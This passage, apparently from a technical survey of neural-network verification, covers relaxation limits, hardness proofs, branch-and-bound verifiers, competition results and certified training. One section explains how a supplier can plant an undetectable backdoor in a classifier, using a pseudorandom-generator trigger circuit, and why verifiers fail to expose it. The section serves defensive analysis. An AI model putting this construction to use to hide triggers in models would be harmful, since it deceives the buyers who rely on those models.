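The Lagrangian method keeps every ReLU exact, but its best bound only equals the triangle's. As the earlier example showed, each neuron's problem is to maximise a linear function, and replacing the activation's graph with its convex hull doesn't change the maximum. Salman and colleagues used this to prove the same limit for other activations. The exact problem and the best layerwise relaxation of individual activations have the same dual function, so strong duality for the relaxed problem gives

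true maximum of g ≤ best Lagrangian bound = maximum of g over the relaxation.

Ordinary verification problems can violate Slater's condition, so it is not enough to prove the last equality. For example, a limit on a later neuron can force an earlier one to take its largest possible value, leaving no strictly feasible point. Salman and colleagues instead studied how much the optimum changes when the constraints shift slightly.

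The theorem requires that no two outputs of an activation layer depend on the same input. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh layers satisfy this, as does max pooling over non-overlapping windows. Softmax does not, because each of its outputs depends on all its inputs.

For the network with the unreachable midpoint, the exact Lagrangian therefore also gives a lower bound of 0 on f, and optimising the same multipliers better cannot improve it. A tighter bound needs a different dual, such as a semidefinite dual with multipliers for quadratic constraints, or the functional Lagrangian, which uses nonlinear functions in place of linear ones. In both, the neuron's problem is to maximise a nonlinear function of its input and output, so the argument about convex hulls doesn't apply.

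### How loose linear relaxations were in 2019

Salman and colleagues measured how much this limit matters in practice by solving about 100 million linear programs, which took 22 CPU-years. The table gives results for an MNIST classifier design with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The error is the share of test images that some allowed change to the pixels causes the network to misclassify. Attacks give a lower bound on this error, and certificates give an upper bound. The exact solver, which used mixed-integer programming, had a time limit of one hour and often returned only a range.

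| Training | Largest pixel change ε | Error found by attacks | Range from exact solver | Upper limit from linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 53.37% | 53.37–94.04% | 97.95% |
| On attacked images | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% |
| On attacked images | 0.05 | 6.06% | 6.11–11.38% | 23.29% |
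| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% |
| For a good dual bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% |
| For a good dual bound | 0.2 | 33.85% | 36.33% | 37.50% |

For the network trained on attacked images with ε = 0.1, attacks found an error of 15.86%, while the best linear relaxation gave an upper bound of 61.59%. The exact solver lowered that bound to 34.37%, so at least 27 of the 46 percentage points between the attack error and the relaxation's bound came from the relaxation. Most of the remaining gap is unexplained because the exact solver ran out of time.

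Training made a large difference to how loose the bound was. The network trained for a good dual bound had the same architecture, but at ε = 0.1 its linear certificate gave an error bound less than 3 percentage points above the exact error.

The rows for ordinary training show the effect of the radius most clearly because they all describe one network. For the other two kinds of training, Salman and colleagues trained a new network for each ε. With ordinary training, the gap between attacks and certificates grew from 16 points at ε = 0.02 to 45 at 0.03. It was still 45 at 0.05, but there the relaxation could certify only about 2% of the images, so the gap could hardly grow further.

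These figures are for linear relaxations as of 2019, and later methods have passed the limit of those relaxations. The semidefinite and affine-image results in the previous two sections came within about 8 points of the attack limit on some MNIST networks, but fell 13 to 31 points short of it on CIFAR-10. Those experiments used other networks, so we can't infer from them how much of the 46-point gap a current verifier would close.

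### Measurements against width and depth

Salman and colleagues also compared the largest radius they could certify around an image with the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded. They expressed the gap as a percentage of the attack radius, so a gap of 50% means the attack radius was twice the certified one. The table shows the median gap over ten MNIST images for the best linear relaxation. A dash means they reported no result.

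| Network | Ordinary training | Trained on attacked images | Trained for a good dual bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hidden layers of 100 neurons | 46% | 33% | 21% |
| 9 hidden layers of 100 neurons | 57% | 64% | 26% |
| 9 hidden layers of 500 neurons | 63% | 79% | – |
| Convolutional, width 1 | 53% | 38% | 31% |
| Convolutional, width 2 | 60% | 42% | 21% |
| Convolutional, width 4 | 63% | 55% | 29% |
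| Convolutional, width 8 | 69% | 56% | – |

Going from two to nine hidden layers increased the gap for all three kinds of training, most of all for training on attacked images. In a separate pair of convolutional networks, doubling the number of convolutional layers raised the gap from 55% to 79% after ordinary training but left it at 36% after training on attacked images.

Wider networks had larger gaps on MNIST, except those trained for a good dual bound. On CIFAR-10 the gap did not change steadily with width. At widths 1, 2 and 4, it was 39%, 52% and 33% with ordinary training, and 42%, 26% and 43% with training on attacked images.

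With only ten images per network, differences of a few points mean little. Part of each gap may also exist because the attacks missed smaller changes that would have succeeded. The evidence supports a gap that grows with depth and width for some small MNIST networks, the largest fully connected one having 4,500 hidden neurons. Extending this trend to networks with billions of parameters is an extrapolation.

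Salman and colleagues name unstable neurons as one source of looseness but do not plot the gap against their number. The effect of that number is hard to separate from the effect of the radius, because a larger input set makes more neurons unstable and also enlarges the triangles of those that were already unstable. In the chain of maximums, the gap rises with each unstable neuron, but the network with five unstable neurons can have a gap of any size, so the count alone predicts the gap poorly.

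### Hardness and the length of certificates

Some looseness would remain even with a much better relaxation, because verification is a hard computational problem. A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" has one. A proof is short if its length grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

The problem of deciding whether a ReLU network has an unacceptable input is in NP, since such an input is itself the proof. Verification is the complementary problem of deciding whether every input is acceptable. It is coNP-complete, so every problem in coNP can be translated into it. If every safe network had a short certificate, every problem in coNP would therefore have short proofs, and NP would equal coNP.

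Therefore, unless NP = coNP, any method whose certificates are always short must fail to certify some safe networks. This applies to linear and semidefinite certificates, and to any other form of certificate invented later.

The completely positive program is exact and has a moderate number of multipliers, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it only moves the difficulty of a mixed-integer program from searching through many cases to satisfying a condition on a matrix. Its dual certificate has to be a copositive matrix, one whose quadratic form is never negative on vectors without negative entries. Testing whether a matrix is copositive is coNP-complete, so the certificate can be short but is hard to check.

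Older hardness proofs used one neuron for each variable of a logic puzzle, which left open whether narrow networks are easy to verify. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (October 2026), Bournez, Cohen and colleagues proved that verification is coNP-complete even for networks with four neurons per layer and a single input between 0 and 1.

Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables so that a list of three-part conditions holds. They encode all n values as one number in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, true, false, true becomes 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 29/64. The unused digits leave gaps between the codes, and these gaps are necessary because the network computes a continuous function, which cannot jump from one value to another. Later layers read the digits one at a time and test the conditions.

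But the input can be any real number, and most numbers are not codes, so the first part of the network applies a folding function n times. The result is zero only very close to the 2ⁿ valid codes, and one neuron in each later layer carries any error forward to the output. The network can reach its target output only if the puzzle has a solution.

Networks with one neuron per layer are easy, because their output only rises or only falls as the input increases. For arbitrary inputs between 0 and 1, it is still unknown how hard the problem is at widths 2 and 3. Bournez and colleagues also proved that approximating the minimum output to within a certain constant is NP-hard. So unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a bound that is always that close to the true minimum.

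The networks in this proof are very unlike trained ones. They can magnify a small difference in the input by a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle. The proof rules out a fast and exact verifier for all narrow networks, but a network trained for a real task may still be easy to certify.

### Networks built by an adversary

That hope is weaker when the network comes from someone who wants verification to fail. An undetectable backdoor is a trigger that causes bad behaviour and that nobody can efficiently detect without a secret key. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) constructs such backdoors, one of them from digital signatures. A simpler construction shows what they imply for certificates.

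A pseudorandom generator G is a cryptographic function that turns a secret key of n bits into a string of 2n bits that no efficient program can distinguish from a random string. A supplier gives a classifier an extra circuit that computes G(x), where x is some of the input bits, and compares the result with a fixed string t. If they match, the network misbehaves. ReLU units can implement the circuit, and a few more can prevent inputs that are not exactly 0 or 1 from triggering the misbehavior.

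If the supplier chose a key k and set t = G(k), then k is a trigger. If t is a random string, there is almost certainly no trigger, because only 2ⁿ of the 2²ⁿ possible strings come from a key. The two networks differ only in t.

A sound verifier never certifies the network with the trigger. If it were also fast and certified a noticeable share of the harmless networks, anyone could use it to distinguish the output of G from random strings, which contradicts the assumption about G. Every fast, sound verifier must therefore return "unknown" for nearly all the harmless networks.

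A buyer thus learns almost nothing from a failed verification about whether a network of this kind has a backdoor. A valid certificate still rules out every trigger inside the input set X, however well the supplier hid it. The buyer can ask the supplier for a certificate and reject the network without one. The choice of X is then crucial, because a certificate for small regions around test images does not rule out a trigger outside them.

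## Tightening bounds by splitting cases and adding constraints

Dividing the input set into suitable pieces can restore exact bounds, and the leading verifiers search for such pieces automatically. Their method, branch-and-bound, first computes a bound for the whole problem. If the bound is too loose to prove the specification, the verifier splits the problem into cases and repeats this on each one. Adding constraints that remove impossible points from the relaxation can reduce the number of cases.

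### Splitting a neuron

The triangle relaxation gives the network y = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) an upper bound of 1.5, although its true maximum is 1. Splitting the problem on the sign of x₁ − x₂ lowers the bound to 1. If the unit is active, it outputs x₁ − x₂, so y = x₁ ≤ 1. If it is inactive, it outputs 0, so y = x₂ ≤ 1.

Once a verifier has fixed the state of every unstable neuron, the network is linear and a linear program gives its exact maximum. Branch-and-bound on a ReLU network is therefore complete, with at most 2ᴺ cases for N unstable neurons. It usually needs far fewer, because the bound for many cases is good enough long before every neuron is fixed.

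A verifier can also split the input set, for instance by halving the range of one input. This works well for networks with few inputs. Halving every range once gives 32 boxes for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but 2³⁰⁷² for a small colour photograph.

### The certificate becomes a tree

The proof is now a tree. Each branching point records which neuron the verifier split, and each leaf holds the multipliers that prove the bound for its case. The proof for y has two leaves. Apart from the multipliers for the network's equations, one leaf needs only a multiplier of 1 on x₁ ≤ 1, and the other needs only a multiplier of 1 on x₂ ≤ 1.

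The size of the tree depends heavily on the order of the splits. In the earlier chain of comparisons that finds the maximum of d inputs, suppose we split the last ReLU first. In the inactive case, the output is the last input, which is at most 1, so that branch is finished. In the active case, the output is the maximum of the other d − 1 inputs. Repeating this gives d leaves. Starting with the first ReLU instead leaves the rest of the chain in both branches, so the number of leaves doubles at every step. For 20 inputs, splitting the last ReLU first gives 20 leaves instead of 524,288.

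Sometimes no order of splitting helps. For example, the sum of 50 copies of y, each with its own two inputs, has a true maximum of 50 but a triangle bound of 75. Each split lowers the bound by 0.5, so proving that the sum never exceeds 60 takes 30 splits on every path through the tree, which produces 2³⁰ leaves, or about a billion.

### Split constraints as multipliers

Each case also comes with an inequality on the input s of the split neuron: s ≥ 0 if it is active and s ≤ 0 if it is inactive. The proof for y did not need these inequalities, but other proofs do. Consider again

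h = x₁ − x₂ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

which is never positive. In the active case h is 0. In the inactive case h = x₁ − x₂, which can be as large as 1 on the whole box. A verifier that ignored the inequality x₁ ≤ x₂ would get a worse bound after the split than α-CROWN got before it, which was 0.

β-CROWN gives the inequality a multiplier β ≥ 0. Since −β(x₁ − x₂) is never negative in the inactive case, adding it to h gives a valid upper bound:

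h ≤ (1 − β)(x₁ − x₂) ≤ |1 − β|.

At β = 1 the bound is 0, which is exact. In the backward pass, where ν is the coefficient on a neuron's output, only the rule for split neurons changes:

| Split neuron | Coefficient on its input |
|---|---|
| Fixed as active | μ = ν + β |
| Fixed as inactive | μ = −β |

The rest of the pass stays the same, so a GPU can bound many cases at once while gradient steps improve α and β together.

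### Cutting planes and integer variables

A cutting plane is a linear inequality that removes some relaxed points without removing any that matter to the proof. One example is the joint constraint z ≤ 1 − x₂ from the previous section, where z is the ReLU's output. It removes the relaxed point x₁ = x₂ = 1, z = 1/2, which gave the bound of 1.5. Each cut adds one multiplier to the dual. For the sum of 50 copies, 50 such cuts lower the bound from 75 to 50 without splitting.

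One way to find cuts is to write the network as a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable neuron, with input range l to u, gets a variable a that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ ua and z ≤ s − l(1 − a).

With a = 0 these constraints force z = 0, and with a = 1 they force z = s. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, they reduce to the triangle. Any inequality that holds for all whole-number values of a, such as z ≤ 1 − x₂, is a valid cut.

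A verifier can also derive cuts from finished branches. Suppose it has proved that the specification holds whenever neuron 1 is active and neuron 2 is inactive. Any remaining counterexample must then satisfy a₁ ≤ a₂, so the verifier can add this inequality to all other branches. The inequality excludes some real runs of the network, but only runs already proved acceptable. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list such inferred cuts among the techniques in α,β-CROWN. NeuralSAT learns similar rules as logical clauses.

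Solving the full mixed-integer program gives the exact maximum but is usually practical only for small networks. Requiring whole numbers for selected neurons and keeping the triangle relaxation for the others still gives a valid upper bound. Tools also combine the approaches. α,β-CROWN uses a mixed-integer formulation on smaller networks, and the verifier Bright can pass individual branches to a mixed-integer solver.

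### Shrinking the region left to search

Splitting a neuron narrows the set of inputs, which should also narrow the ranges of all the other neurons. But verifiers usually keep the ranges they computed at the start, because recomputing them for every case takes too long. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) gives an example with intermediate layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, where a full recomputation can take 10 seconds per case. Its method keeps the linear bounds from the first pass and evaluates them again on the smaller input set, which takes 0.3 seconds.

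The two-input network shows how the input set shrinks. Suppose y must not exceed 1.2. The backward pass gave

y ≤ x₁/2 + x₂/2 + 1/2,

so a counterexample needs x₁ + x₂ > 1.4. Neither input can exceed 1, so both must be above 0.4, and the verifier can discard the rest of the box. On the smaller box x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.6 and 0.6, the triangle is smaller, and the bound on y falls to 1.3. A second round raises the lower limit on both inputs to 0.8 and brings the bound down to 1.1. This proves the specification without a single split, although the original relaxation could not prove it. When the limit is close to the true maximum, clipping works less well. With a limit of 1.01, the same procedure takes 49 rounds, while one split is enough.

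Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping, because the region that remains is always a box. Their other algorithm, complete clipping, uses the constraint itself to tighten a neuron's bounds. Suppose the network has another neuron with input 1.2 − x₁ − x₂. On the box where x₁ and x₂ are both at least 0.4, the neuron's input can reach 0.4, so the neuron is unstable. Adding β(x₁ + x₂ − 1.4) to the neuron's input with β = 1 gives an upper bound of −0.2, which proves the neuron is inactive everywhere a counterexample could be.

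With one constraint, the algorithm can find the best β without a gradient search. The bound is piecewise linear in β, and its slope changes only where some input's coefficient becomes zero, so the algorithm sorts those values of β and picks the best. With several constraints, it optimises one multiplier at a time. In a comparison by Zhou and colleagues, this method took 0.0028 seconds per round on a graphics processor. A commercial linear-programming solver, stopped after ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds and was about as accurate.

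Zhou and colleagues report up to 96% fewer subproblems than α,β-CROWN without clipping. Wizwand, a website that collects published benchmark results, lists the subproblem counts for two benchmarks, one on the stability of neural controllers (*Neural Network Verification on lsnc VNN-COMP*) and one on networks used inside computer systems such as databases (*Neural Network Verification on nn4sys VNN-COMP*).

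| Benchmark | Method | Subproblems | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller stability | α,β-CROWN | 142,293,985 | 115 s |
| Controller stability | Relaxed clipping | 92,402,227 | 99 s |
| Controller stability | Complete clipping | 5,334,421 | 84 s |
| Computer systems | α,β-CROWN | 4,440,252 | 1,581 s |
| Computer systems | Relaxed clipping | 2,691,750 | 1,194 s |
| Computer systems | Complete clipping | 2,141,288 | 2,846 s |

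All three methods verified the same number of properties, 40 on the first benchmark and 194 on the second. Clipping adds work to each subproblem, so the running time did not fall as much as the number of subproblems. On the controllers, the number of subproblems fell by 96% and the running time by 27%. On the computer systems, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but took 80% longer.

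### Competition results in 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP is the broadest test of these methods. In 2025, eight teams entered and one withdrew. The competition had 16 regular benchmarks, chosen by at least half of the participants, and 9 extended ones. By Kaulen and colleagues' count, α,β-CROWN found a proof or a counterexample for 2,575 of the 2,699 regular problems (95%).

The organisers presented the 2026 results in Lisbon in July. Eleven teams entered 13 tools, and there were 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of 3,373 regular problems (94%) with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent.

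These totals give a lot of weight to small networks. Almost a third of the 2026 problems came from one sentence-classification benchmark, whose networks have a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. Without that benchmark, α,β-CROWN's share falls to 91%.

SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, gives some idea of how much splitting contributes. It runs an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far below the winner's total, but only 544 proofs. On ACAS Xu it proved 54 properties, compared with 139 for α,β-CROWN. The comparison exaggerates the effect of splitting, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and some benchmarks leave out problems that CROWN alone can prove.

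The table shows α,β-CROWN's 2026 results on different kinds of benchmarks. A time limit marked "average" is the benchmark's total time divided by the number of problems.

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, fully connected | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Image classifiers, fully connected | 575,000–1.1 million | 30 s (average) | 25 | 127 | 84.4% |
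| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
| Traffic signs, binarised | 905,000–1.7 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 20 min (average) | 18 | 0 | 100% |

Since 2025, the share of problems solved has risen from 64.5% to 80% on the CIFAR-100 networks but fallen from 62.5% to 61.5% on the vision transformers. Some of the problems differed between the two years, so small changes mean little.

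### The largest network and the routine size

VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, is the largest network in the competition on which any tool proved a property. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG16 properties. But these properties were selected, and some allow only a single pixel to change, which probably leaves most neurons stable.

Parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers have about a two-thousandth as many parameters as VGG16, but more than a third of their verification problems remained unsolved, even with each pixel allowed to change by only 1/255. No tool proved any property of the binarised traffic-sign networks, whose weights and activations are restricted to two values.

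Benchmark designers often filter out easy problems, so the benchmark shares don't show what share of ordinary images a tool can certify. Ladner and colleagues also give results on complete test sets of 10,000 images for each of six convolutional classifiers trained to be easy to certify, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of the 60,000 problems undecided, or 5%. It did worst on a wide CIFAR-10 network with changes of up to 2/255. The network classified 85.4% of the images correctly, and the verifier certified 60.3% and ran out of time on 14.3%.

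Tools now routinely succeed on networks with up to a few million parameters if training has made the network easier to certify or the input set has few dimensions. Otherwise, they can fail on much smaller networks.

### Wrong answers

Branch-and-bound is sound in theory, but some verifiers gave wrong answers in practice. One 2025 benchmark consisted of 50 problems with counterexamples that its designers had hidden from standard attacks. α,β-CROWN found all 50. NeuralSAT wrongly classified 12 of the problems as safe, and CORA wrongly classified 18 as safe.

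The organisers scored that competition twice, because rounding sometimes made a counterexample work on one machine and fail on another. The strict scoring accepted only counterexamples that worked on the organisers' machine, and it gave NeuralSAT and CORA points for those 30 false proofs. The other scoring allowed a tolerance of one millionth and counted them as errors. Across all regular benchmarks, the number of penalties changed as follows:

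| Tool | Strict scoring | With tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |

SobolBox bases its safety claims on sampling, and its developer calls them unsound. NNV has a statistical mode that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain its errors.

In 2026, the organisers let a counterexample overturn another tool's proof only if it worked exactly in a fixed reference environment. They penalised tools that year for wrong answers and for missing or invalid counterexamples. NeuralSAT received 94 penalties, α,β-CROWN received one, and Vibecheck and PyRAT received none. α,β-CROWN's penalty was probably for an invalid counterexample, because no other tool solved that problem and so none could have refuted a claim of safety.

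A tool called ACT declared all 200 vision-transformer problems safe in 2026, while no other tool proved more than 123. ACT received full marks, but the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all problems with known counterexamples and warned that the benchmark might not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks, so its perfect score is weak evidence that all 200 properties hold. The organisers' long-term goal is to require a proof with every claim of safety.

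## Training networks so that they can be certified

Verifiers treat a network's weights as constants, while certified training adjusts the weights so that a verifier's bounds become tight enough to prove the specification. Much of the success of current verification tools depends on certified training, but networks trained this way make more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

### A certified bound as a loss

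Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss. If gⱼ is the score for the wrong label j, the loss on one image is

log(1 + Σ exp(gⱼ)),

where the sum runs over all wrong labels. The loss rises with every score. If we replace each gⱼ with an upper bound Gⱼ that holds for every permitted change to the image, the result is therefore at least as large as the loss on the worst permitted input. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, credit this certified loss to Wong and Kolter. When it falls below log 2, or about 0.69, the exponentials add up to less than 1, so every Gⱼ is negative. The loss value then proves that no permitted change alters the label.

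Adversarial training, the main alternative, runs an attack on each image and computes the loss at the input the attack finds. That loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so it can be low even when the worst-case loss is high.

Weak duality makes the certified loss easy to train with because it replaces the search for the worst input with a minimisation over multipliers. An optimiser can lower the loss by adjusting the weights and multipliers together, or it can adjust only the weights while a fixed formula sets the multipliers, as in Wong and Kolter's dual network.

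### What changes inside the network

In Wong and Kolter's bound, every unstable neuron with a positive coefficient ν adds −ν·ul/(u − l) to the score. This term disappears once the neuron is active or inactive on the whole input set, so training can lower the loss by making neurons stable.

A loss that uses interval arithmetic also penalises large weights. If r lists the half-widths of the ranges entering a linear layer, the ranges leaving it have half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Suppose a neuron receives 10a − 9b, where units a and b always have the same output, so the neuron's input equals a. If both ranges have half-width 0.1, interval arithmetic gives this input a half-width of 1.9. Replacing the weights with 1 and 0 leaves the function unchanged but reduces the half-width to 0.1. Training therefore tends to remove large weights that cancel each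 other. It also favours neurons that are inactive on the whole input set, because their output is exactly 0.

Experiments support part of this account. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for certified training methods, found that certified networks have sparser activations and less fragmented loss surfaces. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues found that neurons stabilised during training with a bound close to interval arithmetic, while training with CROWN left a larger share unstable. Developers also reduce weights directly, commonly by starting from unusually small weights and adding a penalty on their absolute values.

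### From dual bounds to hybrids

Interval bound propagation (IBP), which Gowal and colleagues introduced as a training method in 2019, trains on interval bounds alone. These bounds are so loose on an untrained network that training has to start with small changes to the input. As Kaulen and colleagues describe, the permitted change grows from zero to its full size over hundreds of passes through the data, while the weight on the ordinary loss falls. CROWN-IBP, from 2020, uses intervals for the hidden layers and a CROWN pass for the output, then gradually switches to intervals alone.

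More recent methods combine intervals with attacks. SABR runs an attack and computes interval bounds only for a small box around the input it finds. MTL-IBP keeps the full box but mixes two losses:

α·(certified loss) + (1 − α)·(loss at the attacked input).

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) used α = 0.004 for pixel changes of up to 2/255 and α = 0.5 for changes of up to 8/255.

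The mixed loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst case, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. The final guarantee is still sound because a separate verifier, usually based on branch-and-bound, has to certify the trained network. The small interval term is included to keep the network easy enough to verify. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) shows that accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy) rises as the weight of this term decreases. Certified accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly with a proof of robustness, rises at first and then falls sharply.

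Hybrid methods help most when the permitted changes to the input are small. Kaulen and colleagues tuned IBP and the hybrid SABR on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, IBP reached 71.4% clean and 55.5% certified accuracy, while SABR reached 82.0% and 64.1%. At 8/255 the two methods were nearly equal, with 52.6% and 35.1% for IBP and 54.9% and 35.0% for SABR.

Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, a network of the same architecture already trained adversarially. In De Palma's CC-Dist, the new network learns to match the activations of the teacher's last hidden layer. In Melis and colleagues' AD-CERT, the new network learns to give attacked images the same label probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered ones. Both methods keep an interval term in the loss.

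### Why looser bounds train better

Surprisingly, tighter bounds usually make worse training losses. Jovanović and colleagues trained networks with five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. Each relaxation's tightness score comes from an ordinary network, where a higher score means more certified images.

| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous | Low sensitivity | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
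|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| Intervals with a final CROWN pass | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Wong and Kolter's slopes | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% | out of memory |

(hBox uses intervals for unstable neurons and exact linear relations for stable ones.)

The two middle columns give their explanation in terms of continuity and sensitivity. A relaxation is continuous if its bound never jumps as the weights change. Its sensitivity measures how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights.

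A network with one adjustable number w illustrates both. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, and its output is ReLU(x + w) + 1. For any w between −1 and 1, the smallest output is exactly 1, and intervals give this bound. CROWN's area rule sets the slope of the lower line to 0 when w is negative, which gives a bound of 1, and to 1 when w is positive, which gives a bound of w. As w rises past zero, the bound drops from 1 to 0. The gradient is zero just before the drop, so it gives no indication that the bound is about to change.

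Wong and Kolter's slope changes smoothly with w and gives the bound (1 + w²)/2. This bound is continuous but curved, and the curvature compounds from layer to layer. Jovanović and colleagues measure sensitivity by moving the first layer's weights in a straight line and writing the bound as a ratio of polynomials. The degree is 1 for intervals, but their formula allows a degree of up to 60,000 for Wong and Kolter's slopes or CROWN in a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Functions of such high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

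The clearest evidence about the effect of jumps in the loss comes from comparing hBox with intervals. hBox is provably tighter than intervals and has the same low sensitivity, but its loss is discontinuous and its results are worse. A second experiment varied the jumps directly by widening the intervals. With smooth widening, training on MNIST gave 80.0% certified accuracy. A version with occasional jumps, which was also slightly tighter, gave 81.8%. When the jumps were a thousand times as frequent, certified accuracy fell to 57.0%. A few jumps therefore do little harm, but many can outweigh the benefit of a tighter bound.

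The evidence that sensitivity harms training is less direct. Networks trained with Wong and Kolter's slopes do poorly even though the loss is continuous, and Jovanović and colleagues measured high sensitivity early in that training. But these slopes also differ from interval bounds in other ways, and the networks tested had only three to five layers. A rival conjecture is that tighter relaxations constrain the network too strongly.

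Jovanović and colleagues also proved that, with a perfect optimiser, a strictly tighter relaxation would certify at least as many images as a looser one, because the best network for the looser relaxation would do at least as well under the tighter one. The difficulty is therefore in finding good weights. They tried modifying the relaxations to remove jumps or reduce sensitivity, but improving one property tended to worsen another, and no version beat interval bounds. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) instead keeps the tight bounds and smooths the loss.

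### Certified accuracy and its cost

De Palma compared CC-Dist networks with their teachers, which were trained adversarially but without a certified loss. The comparison used TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, and ImageNet64, which has 1,000, both with images of 64 × 64 pixels. Certified accuracy was compared on only the first 500 test images because verifying the teachers takes so long.

| Data and largest pixel change | Training | Clean | Under attack | Certified, first 500 | Certified, all |
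|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% | – |
| | Certified | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% | – |
| | Certified | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial | 47.2% | 34.2% | 17.4% | – |
| | Certified | 43.8% | 32.3% | 32.6% | 27.9% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | Adversarial | 40.3% | 25.3% | 0.0% | – |
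| | Certified | 28.2% | 17.9% | 5.6% | 14.0% |

The certified networks' clean accuracy was 3 to 23 percentage points lower than their teachers', but their accuracy under attack was only 2 to 7 points lower. The full loss of clean accuracy is larger, because adversarial training had already reduced the teachers' clean accuracy. Larger networks trained only for accuracy exceed 95% on CIFAR-10.

At 8/255, certified accuracy is only 1.3 points below accuracy under attack. A perfect verifier could raise certified accuracy by no more than that, so nearly all the remaining failures are classification errors by the network. Certified training has almost closed the relaxation gap at this radius, but the resulting network misclassifies 45% of unaltered images.

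Other methods certify slightly more. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT reaches 65.1% certified and 79.2% clean accuracy. At 8/255 it reaches 35.8% and 53.7%, below the 40.4% and 54.8% of SortNet, an architecture whose layers cannot increase the distance between two inputs. On TinyImageNet, Kaulen and colleagues obtained 30.7% certified and 39.8% clean accuracy just by tuning MTL-IBP more carefully.

For ordinary ReLU networks, certified accuracy at 8/255 has barely improved since 2021, when an IBP network reached 35.0%. Published figures are also somewhat inflated, because researchers commonly tune their methods on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, their CIFAR-10 results got worse.

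### Designing guarantees in or verifying existing networks

Hardness results give developers a reason to plan for verification during training. Some safe networks probably have no short certificate, but a developer only has to certify the network they choose to train, and many networks may be suitable. Baader and colleagues cite a theorem that, for every continuous function on a closed and bounded region, some ReLU network approximates the function as closely as required and has nearly exact interval bounds. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a network, and the accuracy figures suggest that current methods often fail to find one.

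This approach also requires choosing a specification before training begins. The networks in the table were trained to resist small pixel changes, and someone who later needs a different guarantee may have to retrain them.

Others, including Dathathri and colleagues in their semidefinite work, want methods that can certify networks trained without verification in mind. A company that buys a model, or discovers a new hazard after deployment, may be unable to retrain it. Certifying the existing network would also leave its accuracy unchanged. But branch-and-bound fell far short of this goal on the teacher networks in De Palma's experiments. With up to ten minutes per image, it certified 17.4% of the TinyImageNet sample and almost nothing on the other three tasks. For a small network with a known specification, the evidence favours certified training if users can accept the loss of accuracy.

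Building guarantees into large pretrained models would mean adding a certified loss to pretraining or to a later training stage. The experiments above are far from that scale. On ImageNet64, a seven-layer network took about four days to train and about 12 days to verify. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) cites LipNeXt, a method that extends certification to billion-parameter models but uses Lipschitz bounds instead of convex relaxations.

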